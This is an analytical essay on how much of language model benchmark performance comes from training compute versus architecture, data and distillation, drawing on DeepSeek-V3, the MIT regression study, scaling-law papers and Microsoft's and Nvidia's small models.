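The experts in such a model can train unevenly, a problem dense models don't have. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts early on, the rest learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse by pushing tokens towards less suitable experts. DeepSeek mostly avoided this by adding an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the bias goes down a little for overloaded experts and up for underused ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks, but not their weights in the sum.

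*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the basic design to GShard, a Google translation model from 2020, and to the open-weight model Mixtral and a DeepSeek paper, both released in January 2024. The analysis describes the experts as specialised smaller models, such as one for maths and one for coding. That description is fairly loose, since the router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, though DeepSeek did find that some experts were used much more for certain kinds of text.

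Meta chose a dense architecture for Llama 3 rather than a mixture-of-experts because it expected training to be more stable. DeepSeek reports that its mixture-of-experts training had no loss spikes it couldn't recover from and that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

### Architecture, data and post-training

Mixture of experts explains why DeepSeek-V3 took little compute to train, but it doesn't by itself explain the model's high scores, because a model with so few active parameters could have scored poorly.

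The cleanest test would be for DeepSeek to train a dense model on the same text with the same compute, but it reports no such experiment. The closest substitute is Alibaba's Qwen3 pair, in which the mixture-of-experts model beat the dense one on MMLU with 30% less compute. This suggests that the architecture helps, but doesn't come close to showing a benefit as large as a factor of 11.5.

DeepSeek tested two refinements separately in models with about 229 billion parameters, keeping the data and the rest of the architecture unchanged. The new way of balancing experts raised GSM8K from 70.7% to 74.5% and lowered MMLU from 68.3% to 67.2%. Training the model to predict one extra token ahead raised HumanEval from 44.5% to 53.7%, while MMLU again fell by about a point and held-out loss barely changed. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the increase there is 15 problems, and each comparison used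 only one pair of runs at this size. These look like modest gains, mostly in mathematics and code.

Held-out loss is limited evidence here. DeepSeek measured it on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, where DeepSeek-V3's loss was 1% higher than Llama's. Hoffmann's formula predicts a gap of about 3% for a dense model with 37 billion parameters, so perhaps the inactive parameters made up some of the difference. But the formula also predicts that Qwen2.5 72B's loss should be only 2% higher than Llama's, and it was 18% higher. The mix of training text can evidently change the loss by much more than the possible effect of the inactive parameters.

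DeepSeek's large leads on particular tests probably come mainly from its data. Compared with its previous model, DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and code in the training text and added more languages. Its biggest leads over Llama are in these areas: 12.6 points on MATH, 10.3 on HumanEval and 17.6 on C-Eval. It is level with or behind Llama on English tests of common sense, and on reading comprehension it is ahead on DROP but behind on two other tests. If the architecture had made the model better in general, the gains should have been more even.

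Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model trained with about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute, also beats Llama on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and C-Eval. So a developer could overtake Llama on these tests without using a mixture of experts. But Qwen2.5 has weaker general knowledge, scoring almost 11 points lower on TriviaQA.

DeepSeek-V3 matches Llama on TriviaQA, with half as many active parameters as Qwen2.5 and less than half the compute. The most likely reason is its 671 billion total parameters, which give it more room to store facts even though each token uses only a small fraction of them. DeepSeek's earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, fits this explanation. With 21 billion active parameters out of 236 billion, it scored 80.0% on TriviaQA against 71.9% for Qwen2.5, but did clearly worse on MATH and MMLU. Alibaba may also have used less text that helps with trivia, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the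 explanation is right, it weakens Hooker's view that extra weights are an inefficient way to learn rare cases. In a mixture of experts, extra weights take up memory but add almost no compute per token, and the rare cases include facts that people ask about.

The scores in the table are for base models, so post-training can't explain them. Post-training DeepSeek-V3 took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2%. The post-trained version scores 59.1% on GPQA and 75.9% on MMLU-Pro. Its MMLU-Pro score is 11.5 points above the base model's, though the two set-ups differ. Part of the improvement came from distillation, as DeepSeek trained the model on outputs from its R1 series, which is built for long reasoning. The 5,000 hours don't appear to include the compute used to develop R1, so they probably understate the compute behind the improvement.

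Scale still mattered for DeepSeek, too. DeepSeek-V3 has more active and total parameters than DeepSeek-V2, and DeepSeek trained it on more text. The MMLU score rose from 78.4% to 87.1%, and the MATH score from 43.4% to 61.6%. DeepSeek credits the larger scale together with better data and architecture, but its figures don't show how much each contributed.

### What people expected before the release

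In late 2024, before DeepSeek-V3 came out, some participants in online debates about AI progress cited Llama 3.1 405B as evidence that compute mattered most. Meta had described its methods in detail, and they were conservative, yet the model came close to the best closed ones. This suggested that the leading labs had no secret methods as useful as a large increase in compute. These participants also argued that if better methods could make up for having less compute than Meta, at least one of the several competent teams in that position should have been beating Llama 3.1 405B, and none was. Some commentators similarly thought that the team behind Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from November 2024, was clearly skilled and mainly lacked compute.

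DeepSeek's own measurements suggest that the observation was already doubtful. Qwen2.5 72B, released in September 2024, beat Llama slightly on MMLU and by more on mathematics. One could still argue that Qwen2.5 was ahead only on the kinds of test its developers had concentrated on, because Llama answered more factual questions correctly and had a much lower loss.

DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama on general knowledge, nearly matched it on loss, and did much better on mathematics and code, with less than a tenth of the compute. Its compute was in the range that commentators had estimated for Hunyuan-Large, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, so a shortage of compute could no longer explain why a model trained with that much compute had fallen short of Llama.

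A stronger version of the sceptics' argument still held, against the claim that researchers had already found improvements that cut the compute needed for a given level of performance a thousandfold from the original Transformer of 2017. The sceptics estimated that Llama's methods accounted for a factor of about five, so the full thousandfold gain would have let a developer match Llama 3.1 405B with only 2 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 used about 16 times that much.

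## How much compute explains across 809 models

Several groups have fitted statistical models to dozens or hundreds of published scores at once, because it is easy to find a pair of models that supports either side. In the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues, training compute accounts for 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores among 809 models, and for 45% among the 122 models from major developers. That leaves much of the variation to be explained by the training recipe. But both figures combine small and large differences in compute, and compute predicts which of two models will score higher much more reliably when one has a hundred times as much as the other than when it has twice as much.

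### Families with different efficiency

Two studies from 2024 had already let groups of models differ in how much capability they get from their compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, such as Llama 2 with its 7B, 13B and 70B models. The researchers looked for weighted combinations of the eight scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first, roughly an overall average, captured nearly 80%, and three together captured about 97%, because a model that does well on some of these benchmarks usually does well on the others.

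Within a family, this general capability S rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families, so the same compute yields more capability in some families than in others. The line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family that had a consistent training recipe. But most families have only three to five models, and a line through so few points often fits well. To put all the families on one scale, Ruan and colleagues calculated how much compute the Llama 2 family would need to match each model.

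They also tried to predict performance on tasks that models seem to master suddenly, such as unscrambling words. They fitted their law to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the results of 30 larger ones. The predictions were much more accurate when based on the capability measures than on compute. Scores on ordinary benchmarks therefore predict results on a new test better than compute does, but they are available only after a model has been trained.

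Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, wanted to predict models that don't exist yet. They assumed that a few underlying skills determine all the scores, and that each skill follows

skill = α + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N × log D)

In the Sloth scaling law, only the efficiency term α varies by model family. The other constants are shared, so testing one small model is enough to estimate its family's α and forecast the scores of the larger models. On 12 benchmarks and 30 families, Sloth's forecasts were about as accurate as those of simpler laws, or more accurate.

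Sloth also treats model size and training data separately. A skill that Maia Polo and colleagues call reasoning, which covers tests such as GSM8K and GPQA, depended mostly on size and only a little on the number of training tokens. Another skill, which covers common sense and basic knowledge, depended strongly on both and less on the model family. Two models with equal compute can therefore differ in a predictable way if one is larger and the other saw more text, and a regression on compute alone can't capture that difference.

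### The MIT data and regression

Mertens and colleagues took most of their scores from Hugging Face's public ranking, for models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They added 87 models from TIGER Lab, the group that created MMLU-Pro, although some of those scores were reported by the models' own developers. They collected token counts by hand from model pages and papers. For 16 more models, mostly large closed ones, they had to use size and data estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai.

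Their regression is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

where p is the MMLU-Pro score after correction for guessing and C is training compute. The term δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it captures progress that the whole field shares. The term ν depends on the developer. Ten developers have their own value, and the rest fall into three groups by the average compute of their models, with the group of small developers as the reference. Whatever remains, ε, is specific to the model.

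The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute adds that much to the log-odds. That would raise a score of 20% to about 36%, or a score of 50% to about 69%.

Major developers also tend to use more compute, so the variation attributed to each factor depends on which enters the regression first. Suppose compute alone explained 40% of the variation, the developer alone 25%, and the two together 50%. Compute would add 40 points if it entered first but 25 if it entered second. The Shapley method averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders, which here would give compute 32.5% and the developer 17.5%.

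In the real data, this method attributes 32% of the variation to compute among all models and 45% among those from major developers. The developer accounts for 14–18%, and shared progress for only a few per cent. ε accounts for the remaining 47% among all models and 36% among those from major developers. When the researchers split the major developers' models into two halves by compute, the developer's share rose as high as 34%.

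Fine-tunes probably explain part of the large remainder. A fine-tune is a copy of an existing model trained a little further, and Hugging Face's ranking was full of them. Mertens and colleagues found token counts for 211 base models and applied them to 770 entries in the ranking, so on average more than three entries share one base model's figure. Because fine-tunes of the same base model all have the same compute figure, compute can't explain any of the differences between them. Those differences matter if you are choosing a model to download, but they probably make 32% too low an estimate of how well compute predicts the scores of separately trained base models.

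The shares also depend on how widely compute varies in the sample. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. Among models with similar budgets, compute would explain less of the variation in scores, even if extra compute raised scores just as much.

### From effects to compute multipliers

The regression's effects convert directly into compute multipliers. Multiplying compute by M adds log₁₀ M to its logarithm, and therefore 0.789 × log₁₀ M to the log-odds. Setting this equal to the effect gives

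M = 10^(effect/0.789)

| Effect | Size in log-odds | M |
|---|---|---|
| Shared progress, first period to last | 0.692 | 10^0.877 = 7.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 10^0.357 = 2.3 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 10^0.678 = 4.8 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 10^0.845 = 7.0 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10^1.020 = 10.5 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 10^1.783 = about 60 |

Each multiplier compares a developer with the small developers. Nvidia's multiplier is about the same as Microsoft's. Both companies used larger models to help train small ones, and the study doesn't count the larger models' compute.

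The formula magnifies modest differences. Microsoft's effect exceeds Alibaba's by 0.74, the difference between scoring 50% and 68%, but its multiplier is almost nine times Alibaba's. The formula also magnifies errors. The standard error of the shared-progress effect is 0.128, so even if 0.789 were exactly right, the 95% interval for the 7.5 multiplier would run from about 4 to 16.

That figure also changes a great deal with the sample. Mertens and colleagues report the regression for four sets of models, and the same formula gives these multipliers for shared progress:

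| Sample | Models | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.47 | 51 |

The multiplier of 51 isn't a believable measure of progress. Errors in the compute figures tend to flatten the estimated slope, especially when the sample covers a narrow range, and dividing by a slope that is too small inflates the multiplier. But the 2.2 for major developers is a reason not to assume that 7.5 holds across the whole field. The estimated effect in that sample is also too imprecise to rule out no shared progress.

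The study dates each model by when someone uploaded it, which may also distort the timing of progress. A fine-tune of Llama 2 from late 2024 would count as recent although its pretraining recipe was old, and enough such models would hide progress in the last period. For all models, the effect of the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, is 0.702, slightly above the 0.692 of the last. This dating problem is a more likely explanation than methods improving almost eightfold in under a year and then not improving further.

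### Why DeepSeek looks inefficient

A multiplier of 2.3 would make DeepSeek about half as efficient as Meta. This is hard to reconcile with the results of DeepSeek-V3, which scored higher than Llama 3.1 405B on most tests with less than a tenth of the compute.

The likely cause is how the study counts parameters. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10²⁵. The formula 6ND, where N is parameters and D is training tokens, gives this figure if N includes all 671 billion parameters. It gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ if N includes only the 37 billion active ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, at 4 × 10²⁴. The study therefore seems to overstate DeepSeek-V3's compute about 18-fold, which lowers the model's apparent efficiency by the same factor. The error in DeepSeek's average depends on how many of the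 company's other models in the data are mixtures of experts.

The estimate is also imprecise. With a standard error of 0.224, the multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.6 to 8. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the regression estimates a separate effect for any developer with at least four models in the data. It fits each named developer's average exactly, so the standard errors can't fully account for the chance that a developer's few models were unrepresentative.

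The ranking is quite different among the major developers' larger models. The coefficients imply that DeepSeek was about seven times as efficient as Meta, and that Microsoft was only 1.3 times as efficient as DeepSeek, compared with 27 times in the full sample. Evidently, a multiplier estimated from a developer's small models doesn't carry over to its large ones.

### How often the model with more compute wins

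Models from the same developer also vary a lot in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Mertens and colleagues don't convert this gap into odds, but we can do so with a short calculation.

Assume that the logarithm of efficiency, to base 10, follows a normal distribution. The 90th and 10th percentiles of a normal distribution are 2.56 standard deviations apart, and log₁₀ 41 is 1.61, so the standard deviation is 1.61/2.56 = 0.63. The difference between two independent models then has a standard deviation of 0.63 × √2 = 0.89. A model with k times the compute starts with a lead of log₁₀ k and loses only if its efficiency is worse by more than that. Its chance of winning is

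P = Φ(log₁₀ k / 0.89)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The researchers repeated their analysis with MATH Level 5, where the gap was 186-fold instead of 41-fold, so the same calculation works there too.

| Compute advantage | Chance of a higher MMLU-Pro score | Chance of a higher MATH Level 5 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 63% | 60% |
| 10 times | 87% | 79% |
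| 100 times | 99% | 94% |

These odds apply to two models from the same developer and period. A model trained with twice the compute scores higher only slightly more than half the time, and the advantage is smaller in mathematics, where some developers may have put in special effort. If the models come from different developers, one developer's better methods can offset the other's greater compute. For example, a model with ten times the compute has only an even chance of outscoring one from a developer whose methods are typically ten times as efficient.

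By the same formula, a model trained with 11.5 times less compute than another, such as DeepSeek-V3 compared with Llama 3.1 405B, would score higher about 12% of the time. The formula doesn't strictly apply to this pair because the models came from different developers, but it suggests that such results should be uncommon rather than extraordinary.

Some of the measured spread comes from errors in the compute figures, such as the one for DeepSeek-V3, and from differences between fine-tunes. If two base models are compared using accurate figures, the one with more compute should therefore get the higher score more often than in the table.

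Epoch AI used a different kind of evidence and similarly concluded that developers probably can't fully catch up with rivals that have ten times as much compute. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. It can also copy its rivals' published methods, just as they can copy from it, and some methods help more at larger scale. But Epoch AI says that training on a stronger model's outputs could narrow the gap several-fold, or by more on particular benchmarks.

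### What raised the highest scores

Mertens and colleagues' most prominent claim is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, meaning the highest scores at a given time. They split the log-odds of the top model's score in each period into contributions from compute, shared progress, developer and model. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's closed GPT-4.5, the top model in the last.

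The share attributed to compute depends on how much compute is treated as zero. Mertens and colleagues don't state their zero point, but their coefficients reproduce both shares if it is about 10¹⁸ FLOP. With a zero point of 10²² FLOP, the shares would be about 52% for Llama 2 70B and 81% for GPT-4.5, so the claim is reasonably robust for GPT-4.5 but not for Llama 2 70B.

Their breakdown of the change between two models avoids this problem, because the zero point cancels out. They did one for the frontier and another for the smallest models from major developers that score at least 15% after correction for guessing:

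| Change in log-odds due to | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

After correction for guessing, the top score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% while compute grew about 5,000-fold. The increase attributed to compute alone is larger than the actual increase. In the second column, by contrast, Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Google's older Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the developer contributed about equally to offsetting the gap in compute.

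The −1.3 for GPT-4.5 may be unreliable. It implies that GPT-4.5 was about 45 times less efficient than Llama 2 70B, when each is measured relative to its developer's other models. OpenAI's huge training run may have been inefficient, but OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or data, and the study's figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP is an outside estimate. If that estimate is too high, the regression overstates compute's contribution and offsets the excess by understating the model's efficiency. If it is ten times too high, correcting it would reduce compute's contribution from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the rise.

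A straight line may also fit poorly at this scale. Among the major developers' larger models, tenfold compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, 5,000 times the compute would add about 1.7, which is roughly two thirds of the rise rather than all of it.

To check that their results didn't depend on outside estimates, the researchers also dropped the models whose compute came from LifeArchitect.ai. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3 then became the top model, with 73.2%. Its score is 1.84 higher than Llama 2 70B's in log-odds, and by the study's figures, compute contributed 1.5 of that rise, or about 80%. But the study seems to overstate DeepSeek-V3's compute. With 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model had only four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, which is worth 0.47, or about a quarter of the rise. The check avoids doubtful figures for closed models, but correcting DeepSeek-V3's compute largely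 reverses its result.

The study also leaves out reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Mertens and colleagues had no data on the compute these models use while answering, and counting only training compute would make them look more efficient than they are. When the researchers added the ten excluded reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, the Shapley shares for all models stayed the same. Progress at the frontier then depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Epoch AI thinks the shift to reasoning improved efficiency much more than most other innovations did, so the study's main results probably understate how much new methods have raised the highest scores.

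Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, included reasoning models. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, without using information about compute or dates. On this scale, a model's score depends only on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, close to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Ho and colleagues attributed 0.30 units a year to better methods and 0.27 to compute, a roughly even split that is far from 80–90%. However, using one scale for all abilities is a simplification. Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images.

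### How fast training methods improve

The midpoints of the first and last periods in the MIT data are about 19 months apart, so a 7.5-fold improvement between them is about 3.5-fold a year. That is close to several other estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveyed the literature and found that pretraining efficiency seems to improve several-fold each year, but warned against trusting the specific numbers. One reason for caution is that researchers have measured quite different things.

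Tadepalli collects several of these estimates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured how the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance changed between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a given GPQA score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old architectures with and without particular innovations. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, looked at how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models fell.

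| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training compute, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining compute for fixed performance | 2.7 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model with a fixed GPQA score | 3.2 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed MMLU-Pro score | 3.5 times |
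| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for fixed capability on many tests | 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Training compute for a capability already reached | 16 or 60 times, depending on the method |

The lowest figure is so low because some innovations help more as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations of this kind contributed 2,700-fold, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for the rest. The most important was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers.

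*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives an example. Suppose the efficiency advantage of Transformers over LSTMs was ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale. A developer that switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only added compute would seem to have made a further tenfold efficiency gain by 2025, even though its methods had not improved.

The MIT regression could contain some of this effect, because it assumes that shared progress multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. Mertens and colleagues tested this assumption by letting the effect of compute vary over time. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.64 to the log-odds in the first period and 0.80 in the last. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it was too large to rule out methods that favour bigger models.

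Better data may explain much of the rest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, better architectures and optimisers have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. It checks this against nanochat, a small recent model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about 600 times less to train. It roughly attributes a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to more efficient use of the hardware. Its author claims no expertise in training language models, and the factors are guesses that multiply to 600. A large contribution from data is still plausible on tests of knowledge, because GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit and nanochat from selected educational text.

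MIRI's figures are high partly because they concern catching up to a level of capability that another developer has already reached. Developers can do this with smaller models, better data and training on the first model's outputs. Later models are also more likely to have had reasoning training or been tuned to the benchmarks. The post's forecast for the following year is a 20-fold improvement, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

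In the MIT data, the compute required falls equally fast if one looks only at the smallest model to reach a given score. A model first passed the 15% threshold in January 2023. By the end of the data, the compute required to pass it had fallen 50-fold among major developers, or about 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it had fallen almost 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year.

Such records, like Hooker's chart of the best small models, exaggerate the improvement in typical methods. If efficiency varies as much as it does among the major developers' models, the best of 100 models would on average be almost 40 times as efficient as a typical one. As a public ranking attracts more entries, its record-holders will therefore keep getting smaller, even if nobody's methods improve.

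## Small models trained with the help of larger ones

Microsoft's and Nvidia's small models may look more efficient in the MIT data than they are, because the study leaves out the compute that went into the larger models used to help train them. Nvidia has published enough about Minitron 4B to check this. The model appears to have needed a fiftieth of the compute of Google's older Flan-UL2, but the figure rises to about six times Flan-UL2's compute if the training of Minitron's parent model is counted in full.

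### Phi: training text written by a larger model

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, trained phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python programs. They prepared its training text in three steps:

1. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade about 100,000 samples of public code for educational value. A small classifier trained on those grades then cut 35 billion tokens of code down to about 6 billion.
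2. They had the older GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks. Their prompts varied the topic and the intended reader, because otherwise the model tends to repeat itself.
3. They had GPT-3.5 write 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, which they kept for a short final stage of training.

Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval. StarCoder, an open-weight model trained with about 230 times the compute, solved 33.6%, or 40.8% with a tailored prompt.

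Tests on smaller models, with 350 million parameters, show what the first two steps contributed. Models trained on unfiltered code scored 12.2%, those trained on filtered code 17.7%, and those trained on filtered code plus textbooks 20.1%. Filtering added nine solved problems, and the textbooks added another four. The exercises made a much bigger difference, raising the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 29% to 50.6%. They have the same format as HumanEval's problems, so part of that gain may come from practice for the test.

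By late 2024, Microsoft was using the method on a much larger scale. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The team gave good passages from web pages, books and code to a language model, which turned them into exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks, then criticised and revised its own drafts. For many questions, the team had it write several answers and kept the most common one. They checked code by running it. Synthetic text, repeated almost 14 times, made up 40% of phi-4's training tokens, and rewritten web pages made up another 15%.

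| | Phi-4 | GPT-4o (its teacher) | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.1 | 50.6 | 42.9 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| MMLU | 84.8 | 88.1 | 79.9 |
| IFEval | 63.0 | 84.8 | 78.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 | 5.4 |

Phi-4 beats its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA and MATH. Abdin and colleagues take this as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs. I think that is right in a narrow sense. Majority votes and code checks remove many of the teacher's mistakes, so the student learns from better answers than the teacher usually gives. But sampling several answers to each question takes extra compute, and post-training also used GPT-4o to write and judge answers.

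Factual knowledge transferred much less well from larger models to smaller ones. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone. It beat the earlier phi-3-medium on MMLU, mathematics and code, but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA.

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the total compute behind phi-4, because OpenAI hasn't published the size or training data of GPT-4o, phi-4's teacher model. Phi-4's own pretraining took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Its training data included about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text. If the model that wrote this text had 100 billion active parameters (a guess), generating it once would take 8 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Drafts and discarded answers would add to that. The pretraining figure also leaves out the teacher's own training, which probably took much more compute than generating the text.

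### Minitron: a larger model cut down

Nvidia's method reuses the larger model's parameters as well as its outputs. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, started from Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters, and made models of about 8 and 4 billion:

1. They ran 1,024 samples of text through the parent and measured how strongly each part of the network responded. This takes only forward passes, so it is cheap.
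2. They ranked the parts and removed the weakest. Minitron 4B keeps all 32 of the parent's layers, but each is much narrower, with 24 attention heads instead of 48.
3. They tried up to 18 possible shapes for each size, retrained each briefly on 1.8 billion tokens, and kept the best.
4. They retrained the chosen model on 94 billion tokens by distillation, with the parent as teacher.

In ordinary training, the model learns only which token actually came next. In this kind of distillation, it learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, by minimising

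L = −Σ p(v) ln q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the text says "the cat sat on the mat", the student also learns that "sofa" was plausible there and "treaty" was not. Each token of text therefore carries more information.

| | Nemotron-4 15B (parent) | Minitron 8B | Nemotron-3 8B | Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
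| Training tokens | 8 trillion | 94 billion | 3.8 trillion | 94 billion |
| MMLU | 66.6 | 63.8 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| HellaSwag | 84.6 | 80.7 | 78.5 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 24.1 |
| HumanEval | 35.4 | 31.6 | 20.7 | 23.3 |

Minitron 8B easily beats Nemotron-3 8B, which Nvidia trained from scratch on 40 times as many tokens. But Nemotron-3 is from an older generation, so better data may explain part of the gap. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) also report in *Nemotron-4 15B Technical Report* that the parent model's final training stage included some examples in the style of benchmark questions. Nvidia reused data from that stage to retrain the Minitron models.

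A cleaner comparison is between 4-billion-parameter models made in different ways. One trained from scratch on 150 billion tokens scored 24.4% on MMLU, about chance level. A pruned model retrained in the ordinary way on the same number of tokens did no better, at 24.6%. Pruning followed by distillation on 100 billion tokens gave 37.8%, and using Minitron 8B as an intermediate step raised this to 42.5%.

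By the usual formulas, the one-step distilled run used about 1.5 times as much compute as the run from scratch, because the teacher also has to process every token, although Muralidharan and colleagues describe these runs as using equal compute. The conclusion still holds, because a model trained from scratch on 400 billion tokens scored only 26.2% with about 1.8 times the distilled run's compute. These totals exclude the compute used to train the parent.

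### Adding the parent's compute

The MIT study lists Minitron 4B at 10^21.4 FLOP, the 6ND estimate for 4.19 billion parameters and 94 billion tokens. This figure excludes the compute used to train the parent model, which is consistent with the study's purpose, because Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as part of a developer's "secret sauce". Adding the omitted compute step by step and comparing each total with Flan-UL2's 10^23.1 FLOP shows how much the omission matters.

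| Included in the total | Total (FLOP) | Compared with Flan-UL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B's own training | 2.4 × 10²¹ | about 50 times less |
| + the parent's predictions during that training | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 24 times less |
| + making Minitron 8B as an intermediate step | 1.3 × 10²² | 10 times less |
| + the parent's pretraining | 7.6 × 10²³ | 6 times more |

Even the second row is more than double the first, because the parent's predictions took more compute than the student's training did. Predicting a token takes a third as much compute per parameter as training on it, but the parent has almost four times as many parameters as the student.

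Most of the compute went into pretraining the parent, shown in the last row. That took 6 × 15.6 billion × 8 trillion, or 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 320 times the figure in the MIT data. The total is still slightly too low because it leaves out the brief trial runs and the parent's final training stage, whose length Nvidia doesn't give.

The MIT regression implies that a typical small developer of the same period would need roughly 350 times Minitron 4B's listed compute to match its score. Counting all the compute used to train its parent model would remove nearly all of this apparent advantage. This check is rough because many other models in the data also had help that the study doesn't count.

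### When the teacher's compute should count

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the choices in a formula. With the usual approximations, the total compute is

C = 6 N_S D_S + a × 2 N_T D_S + b × 6 N_T D_T

where N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and tokens, and N_T and D_T are the teacher's. The weight a is 1 if the teacher's predictions count and 0 if they don't, for example because somebody has already stored them. The weight b does the same for the teacher's pretraining, and can be a fraction if several models share the cost.

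If a developer has no large model and wants a single small one, b should be 1, because the developer has to train the teacher first. The same value applies to the question of whether a group with little compute could have produced Minitron 4B on its own.

Nvidia wanted the 15-billion-parameter model anyway, and made two smaller ones from it. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that training all three from scratch on equal amounts of text would have taken 1.8 times as much compute. That saving is real but far smaller than 50-fold. Training the parent alone takes more than half the compute needed to train three separate models, so no method of making the smaller two could have saved much more.

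Minitron 4B's compute would fall below Flan-UL2's if seven models equally shared the pretraining compute of its parent, Nemotron-4. *Minitron-SSM* (2025) uses the same general approach to compress Nvidia's Nemotron-H 8B to 4 billion parameters, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies it to a Polish model. But these start from other parents, so they don't reduce the share of Nemotron-4's compute counted toward Minitron 4B.

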